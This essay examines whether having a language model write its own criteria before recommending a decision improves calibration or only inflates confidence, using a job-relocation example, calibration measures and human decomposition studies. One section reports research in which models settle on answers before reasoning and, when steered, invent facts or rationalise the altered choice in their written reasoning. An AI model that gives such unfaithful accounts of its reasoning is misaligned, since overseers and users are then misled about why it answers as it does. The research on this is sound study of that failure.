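# Does Self-Generated Decomposition Make Language Model Recommendations Better Calibrated or Just More Confident?

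## What would it mean for a model's recommendation to be well calibrated?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, advise people on personal decisions as well as answering factual questions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, examined conversations with about 639,000 users and classed roughly 6% of the conversations as requests for personal guidance. About a quarter of those requests concerned work and careers. Some people who bring a model such a decision tell it to write its own criteria, score the options against them and only then recommend one. This is criteria-then-decide prompting, a form of self-generated decomposition, in which the answering model itself breaks a question into parts. The resulting answers look more careful, but they are better calibrated only if their stated probabilities more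 closely match how often the statements prove true.

Suppose an engineer in Lisbon is offered a two-year job in Toronto and asks a model whether to take it. The model recommends accepting, with 70% confidence. In a new conversation, the engineer asks the model to list criteria before making a recommendation. It lists pay after living costs, career prospects, the partner's chances of finding work, distance from family and ease of return. It weights them, scores both options out of ten and gets 7.8 for Toronto and 6.1 for Lisbon. It again recommends accepting, this time with 90% confidence.

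An engineer who cares more about family than the scorecard's weights reflect can change them and see whether Toronto still wins. Listing the criteria may also have brought in a consideration that the direct answer missed, such as the partner's work permit. But the model received no new facts about Toronto, the firm or the engineer between the 70% and the 90%. The same model chose the criteria, the weights and the scores, and if pay and career prospects overlap, it may have counted one advantage twice. The engineer can't tell from the answer alone whether the extra twenty points came from better use of the information the model already had or just from the tidiness of the argument.

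The outcome of one recommendation can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many statements taken together. If a model is 90% confident in a recommended move and the move goes badly, the model could still be well calibrated, since about one in ten such recommendations should fail.

### The measures

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give the standard formal condition, which in words reads:

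$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A model's recommendations are well calibrated if 80% of those it makes with 80% confidence prove right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its recommendations that prove right.

Real data are too sparse to check every level separately, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

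$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the group of answers in bin $m$, acc is the fraction of that group that is correct, and conf is the group's mean confidence. A lower ECE means better calibration. The absolute value removes the sign of each gap, so a high ECE alone is not enough to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

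The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer proves right and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is again better, and a model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.

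Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 recommendations, and 70 prove right. Each right one contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one contributes $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. Stating 50% throughout would give the same score, while stating 70% would give $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$.

Now let 90 of the 100 prove right. Stated at 70%, they score 0.13; stated at 90%, they score 0.09. Here the bolder number is the better one. The algebra is short. If every recommendation carries the same confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of them prove right, then

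$$\text{BS} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

and only the first term depends on what the model states. More confidence is therefore a fault only when accuracy does not support it.

Writing criteria can make a model's advice both more accurate and overconfident. Suppose it raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and confidence from 70% to 90%. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, but the ECE worsens from 0 to 0.10. An experiment that reports only one of these measures will miss either the improvement or the overconfidence.

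A model can also be perfectly calibrated and of little use. If it states 70% for everything and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but the engineer learns nothing about whether this recommendation is one of the good ones. What is missing is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Suppose instead that the model states 90% for half of its recommendations, of which 45 in 50 prove right, and 50% for the rest, of which 25 in 50 do. It is still right 70 times in 100 and still calibrated, but its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out the general rule:

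$$\text{BS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score a model would get by always stating the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in similar cases. Resin also shows that optimizing for calibration alone can reduce accuracy. One method for recalibrating image classifiers cut the miscalibration term on a 100-category test from 0.039 to 0.003 (both multiplied by 100), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

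The usual separate measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence, so a model that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC even though it is badly overconfident.

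Extremeness, finally, is the distance of a probability from 50%, or $|p - 0.5|$. It measures decisiveness, and anyone can compute it without knowing the outcomes. Brier thought the most useful forecasts were generally the extreme ones, but added that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to match is "fooling nobody but himself". So an experiment in which decomposition pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100% shows a change in extremeness, but not whether calibration has improved or worsened.

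### What a recommendation can be right about

All of these formulas require each recommendation to be marked right or wrong, but there is no ready-made standard for marking "accept the job." At least three standards could be used.

The clearest claim to score is a predicted outcome, such as "You will still be in the Toronto job after a year," because it can be checked on a set date. But it is narrower than the question the engineer asked, since people stay in jobs they regret. The claim a model rates can differ greatly from the claim a researcher scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the items that models recommended existed in the catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, mean stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. The paper attributes this mismatch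 to the models rating how well an item would suit the user rather than whether it existed.

Agreement with experts is a second possible standard, but it causes problems when the experts disagree. If 70% of experienced career advisers would tell the engineer to go, a model that states 70% has described their opinion exactly. But scoring against the majority verdict treats "accept" as simply correct, so across many such cases the model's 70% looks underconfident. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes the general argument that a model reproducing the spread of human judgement perfectly still counts as miscalibrated against the majority vote. Tao and colleagues show a related problem in a small artificial dataset, where a standard correction fitted to majority labels reduced calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised it against the full spread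 of opinion from 6.26% to 9.64%. Even when the full spread is the target, the model is matching opinion, and the advisers may be wrong about Toronto.

The engineer wants to know whether Toronto is the best option for them. We can rarely observe this, because the engineer will live only one of the two lives. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) probably comes closest. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not make up their minds to let a virtual coin decide, and collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on the question "Should I quit my job?". Because the advice was random, he could compare similar groups of people who had received different advice. On important decisions, people advised to make a change were happier six months later, on average, than people advised to stay put.

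That result is an average over volunteers so undecided that a coin could sway them, and it doesn't show which of them should have stayed. Levitt also left out questions such as whether to attend college A or college B, because the colleges differ from person to person and it is hard to know how to evaluate the answers. The choice between this job in Toronto and this life in Lisbon has the same problem. Researchers who study calibration therefore mostly use questions with an answer key, and their results apply to personal advice only by analogy.

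### Four procedures that pass for one

"Break it down" can mean several things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. They differ most in the combination rule, which is the formula or judgement that turns judgements about the parts into one answer.

A model can estimate the probability of an event by splitting it into sub-events. To estimate the chance that the engineer completes the two-year contract, it might assign a 95% chance to getting the work permit, a 90% chance to passing probation given the permit, and an 80% chance to staying until the end given both. By the multiplication rule of probability, the overall chance is about 68%. We can later observe whether the engineer completes the contract.

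Weighing evidence item by item starts with a base rate. If 60% of similar postings run their full term, the odds that this one will are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the firm has high staff turnover, and the model estimates that this is half as likely for a posting that lasts as for one that fails. Bayes' rule then halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. Each further item multiplies the odds again, provided it adds information that the others do not.

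The engineer asked the model to score options against criteria. The written list of criteria is a rubric, and the scores are usually combined as a weighted sum, $S = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the option's score on it. The total is in points, so converting a lead of 7.8 to 6.1 into a 90% probability would require a record of how often options with such a lead turned out to be right. The model has no such record for scorecards it has just invented, so it has to supply the percentage in a separate step, by judgement. This makes criteria-then-decide prompting a harder case for calibration than sub-events or evidence weighing, where the method itself produces a probability.

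In self-critique, the model finishes its answer, then reviews it without new outside information and may revise the recommendation or the confidence. It need not break the problem into parts. A single reply can mix all four procedures, which is one reason people confuse them.

### Reading a model's confidence

The engineer sees a stated percentage. Researchers have two other readings, and the three often disagree.

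Stated confidence is easy to collect from any model, but it depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a bet in which a wrong answer lost two points and a pass lost none. The correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies, but declined the bet on 27% of those questions.

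Confidence can also be measured without asking the model to state it, by using the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up its answer. That probability depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding prompt, and mean token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732. A scorecard adds a lot of preceding text. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, note that written reasoning predetermines the probabilities of the final answer. Once the model has written 7.8 against 6.1, "accept" is nearly the only word that fits, and its high probability probably reflects the fit with the scorecard more than the merits of Toronto.

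The remaining reading is agreement across repeated samples, meaning how often the same answer returns when the question is asked several times. For criteria-then-decide prompting, the model should write new criteria in each sample, because otherwise the count tests only the last step. Agreement is an imperfect measure because a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The two models gave 17 wrong answers, six of which were repeated in all three further samples.

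The experiments disagree on which confidence measure works best. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence discriminated far better than agreement, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on judging whether students' answers met the items of a given rubric, a task fairly close to scoring options against criteria. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Ghosh and colleagues also found a lower ECE for stated confidence than for agreement, 0.037 against 0.070, on 842 questions. In their test, however, stated confidence mostly stayed near the base rate after calibration, while agreement across ten samples discriminated twice as well and had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

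I would not read a general ranking into this.

The experiments differ in model size, task and number of samples, and Meyer and colleagues say their setting does not cover subjective advice. For a comparison between direct and criteria-based answers, it matters more that confidence is measured the same way, with the same wording, in both conditions. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the confidence question but left the answers unchanged, confidence in between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

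## Why could breaking a decision into parts help, and why could it inflate confidence?

The engineer's model raised its confidence from 70% to 90% after writing criteria, though it had received no new information. Such a rise can be justified, because combining several separate judgements can cancel their errors and make the answer more reliable than a single guess. But combining them can also compound the errors or count the same evidence more than once, and the model will sound just as confident. The result depends largely on how independent the judgements are.

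### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the engineer asks how many jobs in Toronto would suit their partner over the next year. A direct guess could easily be ten times too high or too low, which is a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The model could instead multiply three estimates: the number of vacancies in the partner's profession, the share that match the partner's experience, and the share open to someone with the partner's permit. Assume each estimate has a typical log error of 0.4, or a factor of about 2.5.

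If the errors are independent, an overestimate of the vacancies is as likely to meet an underestimate of the shares as another overestimate. The variances add, and the typical error of the product is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69, \qquad 10^{0.69} \approx 5$$

Decomposition has cut the typical error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 5. But the model may have learned about Toronto from text that makes its job market sound better than it is, and then all three estimates will tend to be too high. With a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair of errors, the total becomes

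$$0.4\sqrt{3(1 + 2\rho)}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.98, a factor of about 9.5, so nearly all the benefit is gone. Above a correlation of about 0.54, the direct guess is better.

Correlated errors harm calibration before they harm accuracy. If the log errors are normally distributed, a model that treats them as independent will assign about a 68% probability to its answer being within a factor of 5 of the truth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the answer will be that close only about 52% of the time. The decomposed estimate is then slightly more accurate than the direct one but overconfident.

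In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) set out when multiplying parts should help human forecasters, before testing the idea on people. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the whole, and those errors should not have strong positive correlations. In their example of the danger, two components that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to the method, recommends it only where people can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the target. Relying on confidence is risky with a language model, because its greater confidence in the parts may be unwarranted.

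A scorecard averages its scores instead of multiplying them, but correlated errors weaken it in the same way. If $n$ equally weighted scores have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, they reduce error only as well as this many independent scores:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) provides a rough value for $\rho$. The study had twelve models judge essays and measured "halo", the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence the scores for separate traits. After a statistical adjustment for real differences between essays, the trait scores still had a mean correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If the errors in the engineer's five scores were correlated at 0.264, the five would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent scores. At 0.49, they would be equivalent to 1.7. Essay marking is quite different from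 career advice, so these values may not carry over. Some trained human raters showed as much halo as the models, so this is a weakness of scorecards generally.

One precaution is to have the model judge each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs, citing earlier work on halo in people and models. When a person types "list your criteria, score them, then decide" into a chat window, the model scores every criterion in one response. When it scores ease of return, its scores for pay and career are already in the text it is continuing.

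### One reason, counted three times

Start the Toronto decision at even odds and give the model three considerations: a higher salary, faster saving and an earlier house purchase. It judges that each favours accepting by 3 to 1. If the three are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27 \text{ to } 1, \qquad \frac{27}{28} \approx 96\%$$

But faster saving and the earlier purchase may follow from the salary. If so, the three are one piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, and the right answer is 75%. A model that made a hundred such recommendations with 96% confidence would be right about 75 times, even though every statement it wrote was true.

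Criteria that one model writes in one pass are likely to overlap in this way. The model works from a single reading of the request, so a feature that stands out, such as the salary, can suggest several criteria. The model also writes each criterion as a continuation of the earlier ones, which makes it easy to produce a related idea. If the user asks for ten criteria, the model will usually supply ten, even if the decision has fewer separate aspects.

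Automatically generated rubrics often repeat criteria. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), models wrote rubrics from several assigned roles, and some rubrics contained identical criteria even within one role. Near-duplicates are harder to catch. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a "remove-one test", under which a criterion is redundant if deleting it changes only how many points are available, not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, "faster saving" on the engineer's list would probably be redundant. Models are unreliable at removing such duplicates. When *Rubricon* (2026) combined several model-written lists of suspected duplicates, removing everything on any list lost distinct criteria, while removing only what appeared on every list left some duplicates.

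Some repetition may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* removes only exact duplicates, partly because a concern may be important if several roles raise similar versions of it. That argument is reasonable if the roles are independent, but it gives little reason to trust repetition within a single answer. The argument is also about how much weight a consideration should have in the total, and a concern can matter a great deal to the engineer without counting as three pieces of evidence.

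Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare the mistake to a doctor who counts two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence. They also derive an upper limit on the probability that a weighted rubric prefers the wrong answer:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}\right)$$

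Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ measures how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and correlations of the criteria's errors. The full version uses the less favourable of two values of $\Sigma$, one for each possible right answer. Useful criteria increase the numerator, and correlated errors increase the denominator.

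If all the criteria are equally good and equally weighted, the fraction grows in proportion to $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of scores defined above. With a correlation of 0.5, five criteria are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. Extending the list from five criteria to ten therefore makes the answer look much more thorough but adds almost no evidence. If each added criterion raises the model's confidence, calibration gets worse as the list gets longer.

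Human analysts have a partial remedy, which is to list the ends they want and leave out the means. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends this to British officials who score options against criteria. For example, if they count a training centre's capacity, they should not also count its number of trainers, because adding trainers is only one way to raise capacity. By that rule, the engineer's list should include what the salary is for, perhaps a house, but leave out the salary and the savings.

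### Multiplying the steps

Suppose five things must go right for the engineer to complete the contract, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is $0.95^5$, or 77%. A model that is slightly too cautious might estimate each step at 85%, which gives $0.85^5$, or 44%. An error of ten points at each step becomes an error of 33 points in the final estimate, which puts a likely outcome below 50%.

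With ten steps, the true chance that the contract succeeds is 60% and the model's answer is 20%. The model's caution about each step would therefore make it overconfident that the contract will fail. It would put the chance of failure at 80%, when such contracts fail 40% of the time.

Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky grants that a low starting probability might not have been crazy, but he objects to how Silver reached it.

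The probability given to each stage should assume that all the earlier stages went well. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, which should raise the chance of surviving the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little when they only imagine those successes. They also tend to choose middling numbers, so multiplying enough stages together can push almost any probability towards zero. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) supports this last point with research on human judgement, reporting a bias towards spreading probability evenly over whichever events the analyst lists.

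A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Suppose the model works through the steps to a job with a Toronto employer and gives the partner a 30% chance of finding work. The partner might also keep the Lisbon job remotely, or go freelance. If each of the three routes has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern argues that an invention needs only one approach to succeed, so a flaw in one design doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. Gwern accepts reasoning from a chain of required steps when one of them can't be avoided, for instance because physics rules out the alternatives. A work permit could be unavoidable for the engineer, but a job with one particular employer is not.

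Listing alternatives isn't automatically safer, because a model can push a probability up or down by choosing what to list, even if every number on the list looks modest. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. If the model judges each at 15% instead, the combined chance rises to 56%.

The reply to Yudkowsky is that people forget conditions when they don't list them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, explains that people start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every step succeeds. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman answered that friends had mostly convinced him it would work until he wrote out the steps. He also said he had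 made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had looked for other routes and found them much less likely.

niplav (2024) includes a homely example in a forecasting prompt for a language model. Will my wife get bread from the bakery today? A direct guess might stop at whether she remembers, which has a 75% chance. The chain adds a working car at 99%, an open bakery at 70% and bread still on the shelf at 90%, and the answer falls to 47%. The fall is an improvement if the bakery really is often closed. niplav's best guess is that multiplying steps does push forecasts towards zero, but that the clearer thinking it encourages is worth more. Both effects can occur in the same forecast, and only a comparison with outcomes can show which is larger.

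### Small changes in the weights

A scorecard doesn't multiply probabilities to estimate the chance of an outcome, so its problems are different. Suppose the model scores Toronto and Lisbon on career, closeness to family and housing. Toronto gets 8, 4 and 6, and Lisbon gets 5, 8 and 6.

| Weights (career / family / housing) | Toronto (8, 4, 6) | Lisbon (5, 8, 6) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
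| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | Accept |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | Stay |

No fact about either city has changed. With the weight on housing fixed at 0.2, the ranking of the two cities reverses once the weight on career falls below about 0.46. Few people could say whether career should get a weight of 0.50 or 0.45, and the model has less information about the engineer's priorities than the engineer does.

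Government analysts expect such reversals. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British guidance updated in 2024, gives an example in which a modest change of weights lowers the leading option from 85 to 82.5 points and raises the runner-up from 78.5 to 83. It advises analysts to test for this before they rely on a ranking. The guidance also warns against weighting a criterion by its importance alone. Safety matters greatly in a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars being considered are about equally safe. On the engineer's scorecard, housing scores 6 in both cities, so its weight of 0.2 makes both totals look more substantial but doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

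A lead in points is not a probability, but one could calculate how often Toronto wins as the weights vary. If the weight on career is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight on family is 0.8 minus that, Toronto wins about 71% of the time. This figure reflects uncertainty about what the engineer values. It doesn't account for possible errors in the scores, or measure how likely the engineer is to be glad of the move.

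### Criteria that fit an answer already chosen

Everything so far assumes that the criteria come first and the recommendation follows from them. A model may instead lean towards an answer from the start and write criteria that suit it. Suppose it leans towards Toronto and such leanings are right 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. It then writes three criteria and treats each as independent evidence of 3 to 2 for Toronto:

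$$\frac{7}{3} \times 1.5^3 \approx 7.9 \text{ to } 1, \qquad \text{or } 89\%$$

If the model would have found three equally persuasive criteria for Lisbon had it leaned that way, the list is no evidence about which city is better, and the right answer is still 70%. This calculation comes close to the engineer's rise from 70% to 90%, and it works even if the three criteria don't overlap.

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that models can settle on answers before they write their reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. On three of the four tasks, the probe's AUROC for telling the two answers apart was nearly always above 0.9.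 On the fourth, logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and writing out the steps often made the models considerably more accurate.

The researchers then altered the internal activity to push the models towards the opposite answer. Some models invented facts to support that answer, including one that wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. Altering the internal activity changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the models often justified the new choice in their written reasoning instead of resisting it.

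How much the written reasoning contributes to an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, partway through their reasoning. They compared probes of the models' internal states with another model that read the reasoning so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the other model could. On difficult science questions, the two methods improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the models were using the written steps to work out the answer.

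A recommendation about a job doesn't clearly fit either kind of question. It may involve trade-offs, but it seldom requires a calculation that a model can complete only by writing out the steps. The closest task in these experiments is probably one from Cox and colleagues, in which models judged whether social behaviour was acceptable. The probes scored at least 0.99 on this task, and writing out reasons changed each model's accuracy by less than three points. These results may carry over to personal advice, but the models were small and chose between two set answers.

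Written reasons can still change an answer that the model had formed in advance. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with misleading reasoning on a task about historical anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Writing criteria could therefore correct a poor first impression or spoil a good one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically switch from passing guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. If scorecards follow the same pattern, criteria written after that point can't improve the recommendation, but they can still make it more persuasive to the engineer.

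### What experiments should find

Almost all of these explanations are consistent with a rise in average confidence, so an experiment has to compare answers with outcomes. If cancelling errors is the main effect, decomposition should improve the Brier score, especially on questions whose parts the model estimates more accurately than the whole. If double counting is the main effect, confidence should rise with the number of criteria while accuracy stays flat, and merging duplicate criteria should lower confidence with little loss of accuracy. Multiplying probabilities along a chain should give results that are too low, especially for longer chains, unless the conditions the chain reveals offset this error.

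If the weights a model gives its criteria are unstable, its recommendations on close decisions should change when it writes a new scorecard several times, even if it states high confidence each time. And if models choose criteria to fit their first answer, asking for criteria should raise their stated confidence but almost never change the recommendation. Asking for the criteria before showing the options should then make that rise smaller, because the model can't yet favour either option.

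## Does breaking judgements into parts help people?

Researchers have compared people's direct and decomposed judgements since at least the 1970s. Decomposition has helped most when people estimated very large numbers they knew little about. The gains have been less consistent for probabilities, which matter more to the engineer in Lisbon. Analysing reasons or rating every attribute has sometimes made personal choices worse. The researchers wrote the parts in most of these experiments, so there is even less evidence on breakdowns that people devise themselves.

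### Very large numbers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 university students to estimate quantities such as the weight of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969. About half of the students guessed each total directly. The rest answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of Americans smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day and how many cigarettes make up a pound of tobacco. Simple arithmetic then turned these answers into a total.

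The experiment produced 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The decomposed estimates were more accurate in 11, equal in one and very slightly worse in one. In the first group, the median direct estimate for tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103 and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2.1. Decomposition helped less when the question was easy. Most students had a fair idea of how many families lived in the United States, and their median error was a factor of 1.4 or less with either method.

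Decomposition could greatly improve an estimate and still leave it useless. For one question, people estimated how many postcards with the words "Carefree Sugarless Gum" Philadelphia pupils had handwritten for a radio contest. In one group, decomposition cut the median error from a factor of 831 to 148. The true number was 66.5 million, but it was misprinted as 66.5 billion, and MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that other papers had cited the wrong figure without anyone questioning it.

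Two of the researchers and another professor had written the smaller questions, without knowing the true answers. Armstrong and colleagues also had eleven students break down two problems themselves and gave another eleven a ready-made breakdown. The students who made their own did worse on both problems, though the differences were not statistically significant. A sample of 22 students is too small to settle much, but the result gives no reason to assume that an improvised breakdown works as well as a carefully designed one.

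Armstrong and colleagues expected decomposition to help in most situations. Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong narrowed the claim. They gave ten problems to 280 people, who either estimated each answer directly or worked through parts supplied to them. The errors below are the factors by which typical estimates were too high or too low, so a factor of 1 would be perfect.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct error | Decomposed error |
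|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
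| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

For the six quantities in the millions or billions, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8. This is a large improvement, three- or fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong call it roughly twenty-fold because they subtract one error factor from the other instead of dividing them. For the four smaller quantities, decomposition helped only with the coin.

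The question about Argentine immigrants shows how a breakdown can do harm. People first had to estimate the population of the United States, a nine-digit number, to reach a four-digit answer, and their median guess at the population was wrong by a factor of nearly two. They also disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so the breakdown replaced one uncertain number with several equally uncertain ones.

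It isn't clear how large a number has to be before decomposition helps people estimate it. MacGregor and Armstrong first set the threshold at more than seven digits, then lowered it to seven after reanalysing earlier studies. None of their own problems had an answer between about 4,000 and 3.5 million.

### What happened to confidence

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely it was that their estimate lay within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly gave an average of 38.9%, but only 10.9% of their estimates were that close. Those who used the parts gave an average of 32.6%, and 9.0% were that close. Overconfidence was therefore 23.6 percentage points with the parts, compared with 28.0 without them.

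This modest improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. The decomposed estimates were slightly less accurate by the 10% standard, but people were also less sure of them, perhaps because the extra work made the problems seem harder, as MacGregor and Armstrong suggest. The largest fall in the published ratings was for the number of US presidents, the topic people thought they knew best, where average confidence dropped from 64% to 35%.

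The engineer's model instead became more confident, going from 70% to 90%. Someone who tries to estimate how many pairs of running shoes the average American buys may discover how little they know about shoes. A model can easily produce a score for every criterion, so decomposition may not reveal gaps in its knowledge in the same way. If that is right, the fall in human overconfidence is weak evidence about what happens when a model writes a scorecard.

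The same experiment shows why agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. The middle half of the direct guesses about car accidents lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. People who worked through the parts disagreed more but came much closer to the true number.

### When people write their own parts

*Divide and Conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reports the human experiment closest to criteria-then-decide prompting. The experiment compared direct estimates with two kinds of decomposition, one supplied by the experimenters and one devised by each participant. Participants gave probability distributions instead of single numbers, stating how likely each quantity was to fall within different ranges. This allows a stricter test of calibration, because a well-calibrated person's 80% ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time.

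Neither kind of decomposition made a significant difference to accuracy or calibration. However, direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed estimates too high.

Suppose there are 400 suitable jobs in Toronto for the engineer's partner. Asked directly, the engineer guesses 200 and is 80% sure that the number lies between 100 and 350. After estimating several parts and multiplying them, the engineer guesses 800, with an 80% range of 450 to 1,600. Both guesses are wrong by a factor of two, and neither range includes the true number. The second answer comes with working that someone could inspect and correct, but until they do, it is no more accurate or better calibrated than the first.

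MacGregor and Armstrong note that Henrion and colleagues gave participants in this experiment the US population, which removed one of the traps in the question about Argentine immigrants. The participants also said that the components were easier to estimate than the whole. Some guidance recommends decomposition whenever people feel more confident about the parts, but even with both advantages, the participants' final answers were not significantly better.

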